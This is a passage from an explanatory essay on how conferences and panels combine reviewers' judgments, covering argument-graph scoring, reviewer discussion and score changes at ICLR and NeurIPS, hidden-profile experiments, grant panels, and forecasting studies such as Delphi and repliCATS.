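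Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Ryu and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they thought the task depended more on evidence than on long reasoning. Yet they attributed most of the errors to misunderstanding and faulty reasoning, so repeating the study with current models might well give better results.

Showing Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies raised its score on reasoned criticisms from 0.40 to 0.49 but lowered its score on assertions without reasons from 0.22 to 0.13. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the authors' account biased the model when reviewers gave no reasons for it to check.

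### Where the formulas go wrong

The result is only as reliable as the weights, which somebody has to set. PeerArg uses a sentiment model's confidence, and the AI forecasters estimate their own weights. In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), participants vote on one another's arguments. If a conference asked reviewers for weights, miscalibration would return, because one reviewer's 0.8 would be another's 0.6. If the area chair set them, the result would mostly reflect the chair's own opinions.

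A small change in one weight can reverse the decision. With the favourable arguments counted separately, raising the flaw's weight from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the example paper's score from 0.52 to 0.495, and the paper is rejected. The decision's own starting weight matters even more. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers might reasonably start at 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would cut the score from 0.52 to 0.28. The acceptance line would also have to move, and the formula doesn't determine where.

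Errors in extracting the arguments also build up. Baimuratov and Karpovich (2025), in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks Extraction for Dispute Resolution in Scientific Peer Review*, trained one model to find arguments in the MDPI reviews and another to detect which ones attack each other. The models had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.86 respectively. But when they were run together, the verdict on the paper matched the one from the hand-made graph only 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from choosing between the two possible verdicts at random.

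Baimuratov and Karpovich propose that a person correct the list of arguments before the second model looks for attacks. They expect accuracy to approach 93%, the share of argument pairs that this model classifies correctly. That seems optimistic. If a graph depends on ten such pairs and errors are independent, all ten are right only about half the time, though not every error would change the verdict. In 2024, Baimuratov and colleagues raised the option of having reviewers enter each argument separately and mark what it responds to. Conferences could avoid the extraction problem this way, but reviewers would have more work.

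Many weak points can also combine into a strength close to 1. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) writes DF-QuAD's merging step as a product. Ten minor complaints with a strength of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, so ten typos weigh more than the broken proof at 0.8. A reviewer can therefore lower a paper's score further by listing more complaints. Sukpanichnant and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues' (2019) finding that reviews recommending strong acceptance or strong rejection tend to contain fewer arguments. Adding up points therefore risks giving the least influence to the reviewers with the firmest views.

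The same thing happens with praise. Five favourable arguments of 0.6 combine to 0.99. Even if the flaw is certain and fatal, with a strength of 1, the paper scores 0.495, which is almost neutral. This would not happen if the flaw could also attack the praise, but PeerArg attaches sentences only to aspects, and the algorithm of Gorur and colleagues allows each argument to attack or support only one other. A simpler remedy is to reject any paper with a confirmed fatal error before calculating its score.

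Automatic weighting can also give too much weight to reviews that are fluent but poorly reasoned, and current evidence gives little assurance that language models will check the substance. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two models reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. They found 12.1% of the verified errors, and 22.2% when a sentence in the instructions told them to verify claims. When they were shown the figures as well as the text, they scored the papers higher but found a smaller share of the errors. Stronger models exist now, but a conference would need to run a similar test before letting any model set the weights.

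### Checking and contesting the result

Supporters mainly reply that people can inspect a graph and correct it. A mean score of 5.67 gives an author little to dispute, but an author who sees that an objection received a score of 0.8 and that the system overlooked the rebuttal can point out the mistake, and anyone can then recalculate the result. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for this kind of reasoning with language models.

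Simply asking a language model to weigh the reviews offers no such check, and the model may not weigh them. When Alharbi had the models make editorial decisions, their decisions exactly matched those from averaging the scores. Someone reading only the models' explanations could easily have missed this.

A graph can also show which disagreements matter. If the example paper's favourable arguments are merged, the decision changes once the flaw's strength falls below 0.6. A rebuttal with a strength of just over 0.25 would lower it that far, so the area chair knows the authors' reply deserves careful reading, while a minor complaint probably doesn't.

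A number that can be contested may still be wrong, and checking it takes time. The graduate students who annotated reviews for Ryu and colleagues spent 244 hours on 40 papers, with three people reading each one. That is about two hours per person per paper, so an area chair with 15 papers would need about 30 hours. Checking only the objections that could change a decision would take much less time, but the chair would have to rely on the software to find them all.

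## What happens when reviewers discuss

Most conferences leave the weighing of arguments to people. The authors reply to the reviews in a rebuttal. The reviewers read it along with each other's reviews, discuss the paper and may change their scores. The area chair then draws a conclusion. In the example of the suspect proof, the authors might point to an assumption that the third reviewer overlooked, and the reviewer might raise the 3 to a 7. Or the two favourable reviewers might check the step, find that it fails and lower their 7s. In either case, the scores would move closer together because reviewers had corrected a mistake.

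Scores can also converge because reviewers defer to one another. Discussion then removes independent opinions without adding information about the paper. The final scores may look the same whether reviewers deferred or learned something about the paper, which makes it hard to measure what discussion achieves.

### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Discussion can in principle lead to the right decision when no average or vote could. Suppose a paper has two strengths that all three reviewers see and three equally important weaknesses, each noticed by a different reviewer. Each reviewer counts two strengths against one weakness and favours acceptance, so an average or a vote would favour it too. If the reviewers shared what they had noticed, they would count three weaknesses against two strengths and ought to reject the paper.

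Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. In Stasser and Titus's classic 1985 experiment, groups of students chose among candidates for student president. Each student had read only some of the facts. A group's members together knew enough to identify the best candidate, but the facts each had read made that candidate look worse than a rival. The groups mostly chose whoever their members had preferred beforehand. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. They spent most of their time on facts everyone already knew, though groups that brought up more of their unshared facts decided better.

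Facts that several people know come up more often in discussion partly because more people can mention them. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), even if nobody is trying to conform.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, reviewers write down what they noticed before they talk, so anyone who reads the reviews can learn of a weakness that only one reviewer saw. But reviewers leave out facts that don't seem important, such as the conditions a theorem needs, and these may come up only if someone asks.

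Reviewers often discuss papers very little. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2016 in which reviewers posted a message in the discussion for only 30% of the papers they had reviewed. In their own study of borderline papers at ICML 2020, they reminded reviewers to take part, and the average discussion had about four messages.

### How scores change

Most reviewers keep their original scores, and among those who don't, the direction of the changes varies by conference. Among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, Arbuzov and colleagues found that 30% of ratings rose and 1.5% fell. In *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), which analyses another set of reviews, 29.7% of overall scores changed, mostly by half a point. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), Gao, Eger and colleagues found that 245 scores rose and 248 fell across 3,870 reviews from ACL 2018. On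 a scale from 1 to 6, the scores that rose went from an average of 2.65 to 3.76 and those that fell went from 4.17 to 3.04, so the overall mean stayed at 3.17.

When reviewers change their scores, they mostly move closer to the other reviewers' scores. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. About three in ten papers had a single review well below all the others, and that reviewer raised the score about half of the time. The conference accepted 53% of these papers when that reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer didn't.

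Gao and colleagues studied what makes reviewers change their scores by training a simple model to predict whether a score would rise, fall or stay the same. Its macro F1 was 0.526 using only the reviewers' initial scores. Using only features of the authors' reply, such as its length, politeness and specificity, gave 0.336, barely better than always predicting no change (0.301). Using both gave 0.540. The strongest predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' average. They attribute this to conformity bias, the wish to agree with the group.

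That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model measured how a reply was written, not whether it was correct, so a reply that settled the dispute over a proof might look the same as one that avoided it. The replies mattered more for borderline papers, where specific and convincing ones tended to go with higher scores.

Reviewers can also move their scores towards the others' for rational reasons. If three reviewers are equally reliable, the best estimate of a paper's quality gives each score a third of the weight. A reviewer who only wanted to be accurate would therefore move two thirds of the way towards the average of the other two. But the conference gains nothing from this, because it can average the scores itself.

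The effect of discussion on the decision depends on which reviewers change their scores. If all three reviewers of the example paper move halfway to their mean of 5.67, their scores of 7, 7 and 3 become 6.33, 6.33 and 4.33. The mean is still 5.67, so the paper still falls short of the cutoff of 6. But if only the reviewer who gave the 3 moves, the scores become 7, 7 and 4.33, the mean rises to 6.11 and the paper is accepted. Score changes at ICLR are lopsided in this way.

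Authors' replies seem to have some effect at ICLR. A 2026 analysis by Louis and colleagues, cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, found that reviewers raised 27.0% of their scores when the authors had replied to the review and 2.7% when they hadn't. Authors are less likely to reply if they have given up on a paper, so the replies didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) found that clarifications backed by evidence tended to go with higher scores, and evasive or vague defences with no change. But bare agreement or disagreement with the reviewer also went with higher scores, which suggests that reviewers weren't responding only to evidence.

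Reviewers also change their overall scores without changing the specific ones, which is a little suspicious. A reviewer who learned that a proof was correct after all might be expected to raise the soundness score too. At ACL 2018, 12.7% of reviewers changed their overall score, but only 5% changed any score for a criterion such as soundness or originality. So at least three fifths of those who changed their overall score changed no criterion score. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) found a similar pattern at ICLR 2025. Some reviewers probably just didn't bother to update the rest of the form.

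### Replaying the changes without the arguments

Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper rose sharply during ICLR 2025, from a correlation of 0.15 to 0.33 among papers that weren't withdrawn. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if reviewers changed their scores just as often, and in the same directions, but without learning anything about the papers. The simulation had three steps:

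1. Generate papers of known quality and give them first-round reviews as noisy as the real ones.
2. Replace each rating with the final rating from a randomly chosen real review that had started at the same score and at a similar distance from its co-reviewers.
3. Accept the top 32% by mean score, once with the original ratings and once with the replacements, and compare the two lists.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
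|---|---|---|
| Reviewer correlation in the first round | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Reviewer correlation after the simulated changes | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Reviewer correlation in the real final scores | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of the list replaced by the simulated changes | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| Share of the list replaced by the real changes | 23.3% | 26.1% |
| Accepted papers in the top 32% by quality, before the simulated changes | 62.8% | 61.3% |
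| Accepted papers in the top 32% by quality, after the simulated changes | 59.6% | 57.7% |

The simulated reviewers agreed more but chose worse papers. In 2025, only 32.5% of the papers that the changes added to the list were in the top 32% by quality, about the same as for papers picked at random, compared with 49.5% of the papers removed.

The simulation was almost bound to show a loss, because the average of independent first-round scores is already close to the best available estimate of quality in the model, and changing scores partly at random can only make the ranking worse. The size of the loss is the useful result, since real discussions at ICLR would have to add enough new information to offset about 3.5 percentage points before they improved the list.

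We can't tell from the simulation whether they do. It reproduced about four fifths of the real turnover, but that doesn't mean that four fifths of the real changes were made without good reason. Suppose every lone critic who raised a score had misread a proof and been corrected by the authors. The simulation would match how often critics raised their scores, but it would be as likely to raise the score of a critic who was right as of one who was wrong.

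Nearly all real score changes were upward, but this does not prove that reviewers were giving in. Authors argue only in favour of their papers, so a reviewer they honestly persuade will usually raise the score. Several reviewers may also respond to the same good argument. The simulation leaves this out, which could explain why real agreement rose further than simulated agreement.

Reviewers may also have agreed more because they could see where the decision was heading and raised their scores. Nearly all of the gain in agreement came from papers that ICLR went on to accept, where ratings rose. The public records don't show whether the ratings rose before or after the likely decision became clear.

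### Whether separate groups move closer together

If discussion helps reviewers judge a paper more accurately, two groups that discuss the same paper separately should move closer to each other's view. If it only makes reviewers agree with the others in their group, each group will become more united, but the two groups will still differ as much as before.

In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the correlation between the committees' mean scores was 0.575 when the reviews first came out and 0.586 at the end, after author replies and discussion. Huang found that papers at the conference usually had four reviews. By the reliability formula for averages, one more independent review per committee would have raised the correlation to about 0.63. Replies and discussion together raised it only about a fifth as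 much.

This may not reflect the full value of discussion, for two reasons. Some authors put more effort into their replies to one committee than to the other, which could have pushed the final scores apart. The comparison also counts rare discoveries as disagreement. If only one committee's discussion uncovers a broken proof, the two committees' scores move further apart even though that committee has become more accurate.

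In the experiment, NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. The committees split on 203 papers. The chairs rejected four of these that one committee had recommended, because of such a flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So discussion within a committee sometimes missed a serious problem, but most of the splits had other causes.

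Grant panels show the same pattern. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes an experiment at the Academy of Finland, which Fogelholm and colleagues published in 2012. They matched 30 reviewers by expertise and randomly split them into two panels that judged the same 65 proposals. In each panel, two members scored each proposal from 1 to 6, and the panel then met and agreed on a single score. The researchers compared the two panels' agreed scores, and separately compared the panels' average scores from before the meetings.

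| How closely the two panels matched | Scores agreed at the meeting | Averages from before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals on which they differed by 2 points or more | 26% | 14% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Proposals on which they agreed about funding | 64.6% | 69.2% |

The first row makes the meetings look worse than they were. An average of two scores is less likely to be very high or very low than a single score, so large gaps between averages are rarer even if the averages are no more accurate. The difference in the last row is three proposals. But the table gives no evidence that meeting helped, and the meetings took a lot of time and money.

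In *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had four panels of experienced NIH reviewers discuss the same pool of applications. Members of each panel agreed more after the discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. Reviewers challenged each other about how a score fit the comments, as in the paper's title, and these remarks influenced the scores. Such remarks can help a panel use the scale consistently, but another panel may settle on a different standard. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine by Hofer and colleagues (2000). When pairs of doctors discussed the quality of patients' care, the doctors within each pair agreed more afterwards, but agreement between pairs did not improve.

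### Whether the first speaker or a stranger's score sways people

One possible cause is that reviewers follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020 on 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had differing scores. For 755 of them, they asked the reviewer who gave the highest score to start the discussion and then the one who gave the lowest to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers to take part kept the participants roughly the same across the two groups, so only the order differed. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

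The requests worked, as the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6. If people followed the first speaker, ICML should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to 1 point more, so any herding of this kind was probably very small.

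Scores still converged, with the spread among a paper's reviewers falling by about a fifth in both groups, but the average score hardly moved. The reviewers who spoke first shifted slightly towards the others instead of pulling the others towards them. Some earlier laboratory studies had found that first speakers have more influence, but those speakers had volunteered to go first, and volunteers may be more persuasive for other reasons. The trial can't show whether discussion improved the decisions, because reviewers discussed the papers in both groups.

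Reviewers can influence each other without saying anything. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 medical school researchers to review 47 grant proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a made-up range of scores, presented as coming from other reviewers. They could then change their own score, and did so 47% of the time. Reviewers in a control group saw only their own scores again, and none changed them.

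The other scores were invented, so who changed their minds had little to do with who was right. It made no clear difference whether the scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own discipline. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers 24% less often than others. If eminent researchers also change their scores less often in real discussions, a panel's result will lean towards the opinions of its most eminent members, even if everyone is anonymous and nobody tries to dominate.

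Reviewers also lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals competing for $250,000. Across both, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.73 points after seeing worse scores and raised them by 0.46 after seeing better ones. Lane and colleagues argue that sharing scores therefore favours safe proposals with few weaknesses over ambitious ones that divide opinion. Among proposals with middling original scores, where reviewers could see either higher or lower scores, the gap narrowed to 0.66 against 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

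In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. One reviewer had given a proposal a 5, but lowered the score to 3 after being shown invented scores of between 1 and 3 from other reviewers. The reviewer explained that the applicants had not said how they would control for a factor that could distort the results. That may well have been a real weakness, but no other reviewer had pointed it out. The invented scores had prompted the reviewer to look for faults, yet an area chair reading the explanation would have taken it for an independent objection.

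In these experiments, negative information influenced reviewers more than positive information, whereas at ICLR scores mostly rise. The most likely reason is that nobody argued for the grant proposals, while authors at ICLR defend their papers at length and in public. This explanation fits the NeurIPS chairs' report that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors. So whether discussion raises or lowers scores may depend on who takes part.

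### When the area chair overrules the scores

The area chair can ignore a score that changed for a bad reason, or side with a single critic against the other reviewers. Conferences don't usually publish how often this happens, but it can be estimated from ICLR's public scores. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025 a random accepted paper ranked above a random rejected one by final mean score 94.4% of the time. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, about 15% of accepted papers had a final mean too low to get in by score alone. An equal number of higher-scoring papers were rejected, so about one decision in eight went against the score order. The same calculation for first-round scores gives 24%, close to the 25% that Arbuzov and colleagues counted directly, so the estimate is probably reasonable.

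Most of these departures involve papers near the cutoff. ICLR accepted 93% of the papers in the top tenth by first-round score and less than 4% of those in each of the bottom three tenths. But it rejected about one in five papers in the second-highest tenth.

A lone critic has somewhat less influence on the decision than a plain average would give them. Of the ICLR 2025 papers with one review far below the rest, the conference accepted 35%, compared with 29% of papers that had the same first-round mean but no such review. In effect, this shifts the decision rule slightly from the mean towards the median. The median is usually a slightly worse estimate, so the shift makes sense only if reading the reviews shows that lone critics are wrong more often than other reviewers.

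The programme chairs of NeurIPS 2025 report that they looked for a consensus between the area chair and the senior area chair when reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair. Many area chairs argued for papers that the reviewers didn't support, and the programme chairs often accepted those papers. The same process led to the rejections of highly rated papers mentioned earlier. The programme chairs manually checked many of the papers whose decisions didn't fit their scores, but didn't have time to check them all.

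An area chair and a senior area chair can therefore outweigh all of a paper's reviewers. When decisions are based on weighing arguments, they should do so if they have found a real error, but they need time to check. The conference had 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs for 21,575 submissions, or about 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior area chair. To recruit that many area chairs, it relied more on self-nominations, so more of them than usual were new to the job. A senior area chair with that many papers can judge whether an area chair's evidence sounds convincing, but can't reread many of the proofs.

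The programme chairs explain that they did not let authors answer the area chairs' late objections because doing so would have added weeks to a schedule already fixed by the conference dates. On an argument graph, such an objection keeps its full weight because no other argument can attack it. An area chair who misreads a proof can therefore do more damage than a reviewer who makes the same mistake, since the authors can correct the reviewer.

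### What discussion is good for

Discussion can be useful even when it doesn't bring reviewers closer to agreement, because it can correct mistakes about what a paper says. Ryu and colleagues found such mistakes in reviews at ICLR, and a paper's authors are often best placed to point them out. A conference that only averaged the first-round scores would leave all of these mistakes uncorrected. Even if only a few corrections change a decision, those few may involve the clearest errors in the whole process.

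Discussion also produces reasons that can help a rejected author fix the paper. In research that Lane and colleagues cite, reviewers report that reading other people's opinions helps them judge a paper. The journal *Science* now lets reviewers comment on each other's reviews before the editor decides. Discussion has these benefits even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, but they don't require reviewers to change their scores in response to each other's.

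Gao and colleagues suggest keeping much of the benefit by showing reviewers the authors' reply but not the other reviews, so that only the area chair reads everything. Reviewers could still correct their own mistakes, and any change in a score would have to come from the authors' arguments or from second thoughts. But reviewers could no longer combine facts that only one of them knows, so the area chair would have to notice the connections. A compromise would be to show reviewers each other's reasons but hide the scores, since the experiments with invented scores show that numbers can sway people even without reasons. Reviewers could still guess a score from the tone of a review, but they would have to respond to specific points.

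None of the studies described here randomly assigned papers to be decided with or without discussion. Boudreau likewise concludes that experiments have largely not explored how to combine individual evaluations into decisions. A conference could run such a test by having two committees judge each paper in a sample, with discussion for only half of the papers. Comparing how often the committees agreed in each half would show whether discussion makes decisions more repeatable. To find out whether it makes them more accurate, the organisers would also need to include papers with known errors, and count how often a reviewer who spots an error convinces the others and how often the others talk that reviewer out of it.

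## Whether exchanging reasons improves forecasts

Unlike reviewers, who can't check whether a discussion brought them closer to a paper's true quality, forecasters can eventually compare their estimates with the outcome. If they each give a probability before and after exchanging reasons, they can see which was closer. They can also see whether the exchange beat simply averaging the first estimates, which takes much less work.

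### Sharing numbers and sharing reasons

People who see only each other's estimates can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Swiss crime figures, and asked for each estimate five times. Between rounds, some students saw the others' estimates or their average, and some saw neither. The students who saw this information gave estimates that moved closer together and became more confident in them, but the group's error did not reliably shrink.

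Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that the effect depends on who sees whose estimates. They put 1,360 people into online networks and let them revise their estimates. The group's average became more accurate in networks where everyone had equal influence, because people whose first estimate was far off tended to revise it more. In networks where everyone could see one central person's estimate, the average moved towards that estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

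The average forecast improves or worsens depending on who changes their mind, as with reviewers' scores. The groups that Becker and colleagues studied improved because the people who revised their estimates most had been the most wrong. At ICLR, the reviewers who change their scores most are those who scored far below their co-reviewers, and one of them may be the only person who checked the proof.

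Discussing a question can improve estimates more than seeing other people's numbers does. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) put general-knowledge questions to 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Nearly all the error left after averaging thousands of guesses is error that people share, so the discussions must have reduced that shared error. General-knowledge questions suit discussion, though, because people can often recognise a good way of working out the answer once someone explains it.

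The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep the benefit of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and answer again over several rounds. The final result is usually the average or median of the last round's answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than pooled independent answers, two in which they did worse, and two ties. Many of these studies showed participants only numbers, so they provide little evidence of how much the reasons contributed.

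The largest test of teams took place in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that their entry, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams that shared information and reasons. The teams were more accurate. But team members could also divide up the research and encourage each other to keep forecasts up to date, and they were trained to work as a group, according to Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. The teams' greater accuracy therefore can't be attributed to exchanging reasons alone.

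### Predicting which findings will replicate

The closest match to peer review is the repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science), in which researchers judge published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. They estimate the probability that a replication would succeed, meaning that its result is statistically significant and points the same way as the first study's. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe the procedure, a modified form of Delphi:

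1. **Investigate.** Each person reads the claim and the paper alone, then gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons and questions them.
3. **Estimate.** Each person privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. **Aggregate.** A formula, such as the plain mean, combines the second estimates.

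Participants do not have to agree, unlike members of a panel that must settle on one score. The procedure also differs from a conference discussion in which everyone can see who has changed a score. The project used it on 3,000 claims in 18 months.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested whether exchanging reasons improves forecasts, using 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, worked in five groups of five at a two-day workshop in Rotterdam. Each group judged all 25 claims, with about 15 minutes of private reading and 15 minutes of discussion per claim. Facilitators, who did not know the replication results, encouraged participants to consider why they might be wrong.

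Discussion lowered participants' Brier scores by 0.03 on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04). Before discussion, individual scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, so the improvement was modest but not trivial. Of the 625 estimates, 254 got better, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same, and 20 of the 25 participants became more accurate overall.

That 0.03 measures how much individuals improved, which can overstate the benefit to the group, because individuals' squared errors also shrink when their estimates converge. If the standard deviation of a group's estimates narrows from 20 percentage points to 10 and the mean stays the same, its members' Brier scores fall by 0.03 on average, but a conference that averages its reviewers' scores would gain nothing from such convergence.

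But convergence can't explain the whole result, because discussion also slightly improved the average estimate. The estimates that got better moved 13 percentage points on average, and those that got worse moved 11. Over all 625 estimates, that is a net shift of about 3 points towards the actual outcome, so the mean estimate must have shifted by the same amount.

It is less clear that people learned anything from each other's reasons. The final averages were on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims, so a group that only became more confident would usually have moved towards the truth. A formula that pushes the average further from 50% can do the same without a discussion. Wintle and colleagues also had no control group that made a second estimate without talking, and thinking again might have helped by itself.

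Some participants may also have known the answers, because the claims came from well-known replication projects whose results were already public. Wintle and colleagues dropped ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked people to stay out of the discussion if they were confident they knew the outcome. Fraser and colleagues still expected some participants to be familiar with some results. One person who half-remembered a failed replication could have improved their whole group's second estimates.

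Getting 21 of 25 claims right, or 84%, is at the upper end of what others have achieved without structured discussion. In four earlier projects, simple surveys classified 58% to 86% of findings correctly, and prediction markets, where people trade bets on the outcome, classified 61% to 86% correctly. These projects used different claims and different people, so the comparison can't show what discussion added.

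### A harder test

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with claims whose outcomes nobody knew. The study took 100 claims from papers not yet peer reviewed, and other researchers ran 29 sufficiently large replications, of which 19 succeeded. The forecasters were 98 people with some experience of evaluating research and 88 beginners, nearly all of them undergraduates. A separate team ran a survey and a prediction market on the same claims.

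| Source of the forecasts | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Experienced groups, before discussion | 69% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Beginner groups, before discussion | 59% |
| Beginner groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Separate survey, plain mean | 72% |
| Prediction market, final prices | 69% |
| Rule based on the original study's *p*-value | 76% |
| Predicting that every claim will replicate | 66% |

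Average accuracy across the two kinds of group rose from 64% to 65%. All of the change came from the 13 claims that the replicators had tested with existing data. On these, the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 65% to 54% while the beginners' rose from 54% to 69%, which looks more like chance than an effect of discussion. A measure of how close each probability was to the outcome barely changed for either group.

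After discussion, neither kind of group did better than someone who always predicted success. The *p*-value rule, which the organisers used to set the market's opening prices, did better than either kind of group and involved no human judgment of the paper. But the rule and the survey differ by only a single claim, and with only 29 claims, even the larger gaps in the table could be due to chance.

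One possible reason for the contrast with Rotterdam is that discussion can only spread knowledge that somebody in the group has. The Rotterdam groups were mostly psychologists judging mostly psychology claims. The COVID-19 claims came from many fields, and neither the beginners nor the experienced participants had expertise in all of them. If so, a conference should expect discussion to help more when at least one reviewer knows the topic well, and to help little when all three are outside their field.

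### Using reasons to decide whom to trust

Even if discussion adds little, written reasons might help identify whose estimate deserves more weight. In the Rotterdam data, people who gave a greater variety of reasons were more accurate. For example, they more often mentioned the effect size or the research field's reputation.

Hanea and colleagues tried to exploit this by comparing 21 ways of combining the second estimates. These included the plain mean, the median and averages that gave more weight to people who gave more distinct reasons, wrote longer comments, gave narrower ranges or did better on a statistics quiz. Weighting by reasons gave middling results on most measures and was among the poorer methods by Brier score. The plain mean also ranked near the bottom, but all 21 methods had Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15, and the researchers consider such differences too small for a firm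 ranking. So there is no good evidence that weighting people by their reasons beats treating them equally.

Extremizing the mean did best overall, but Hanea and colleagues chose how strongly to extremize it using the same 25 outcomes they tested it on. Their setting turns an average of 60% into 77%. That will score well on any set of claims that the average already gets mostly right, but it would make the forecasts worse on a set like the COVID-19 claims.

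Weights of this kind rarely change an average much. Suppose one of five people gives six reasons and an estimate of 80%, and the other four give three reasons each and say 60%. The plain mean is 64%, and the mean weighted by number of reasons is 67%. The people in Rotterdam had also heard each other's reasons before giving their second estimates. If the best-informed person had already persuaded the others, everyone's estimates already reflected that person's knowledge, and extra weight would add little.

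A much larger study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examined the written explanations for 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. A language model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 features, such as whether it used past frequencies, oversimplified the problem or expressed extreme confidence. A statistical model then combined the features into one quality score.

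The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast relative to the crowd's forecast at the time. This correlation is weak partly because even a well-judged 10% forecast looks bad if the event happens. When the researchers averaged a person's scores over a season of at least ten forecasts, the correlation with the person's accuracy rose to 0.51. Explanations that fitted the stated probability, cited facts and considered timing tended to go with accurate forecasts. Those that relied on gut feeling, used evidence one-sidedly or expressed extreme confidence tended to go with inaccurate ones.

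The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Accuracy rose steeply with the score across the worst third of explanations and then almost levelled off, which limited the score's value for pooling. When Karvetski and colleagues kept only the 10 or 20 best-explained of the first 30 forecasts on each question, the average was hardly more accurate than the average of all 30, especially when they used the median, which already limits the effect of a few bad forecasts. Choosing people by their explanations over the whole season worked better, as did choosing them by their accuracy in the previous season.

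Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, and they tended to favor long ones. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length (measured by the square root of the word count), though length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. The raters barely penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast in the researchers' model. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automatic score on the same explanations. Raters also often disagreed with each other about the same explanation, with an average kappa of 0.24.

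People did better in a second forecasting study, where they rated how much an explanation helped them update their own forecast. The correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was 0.19 for human ratings and 0.16 for the automatic score. The events took place well after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes could not have been in that data. Human readers can therefore judge accuracy from explanations to some extent, but how well they do so may depend a good deal on what they are asked to rate. An area chair has some reason to be wary of the impression made by a long, confident review.

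### Blocking forecasts that contradict the forecaster's arguments

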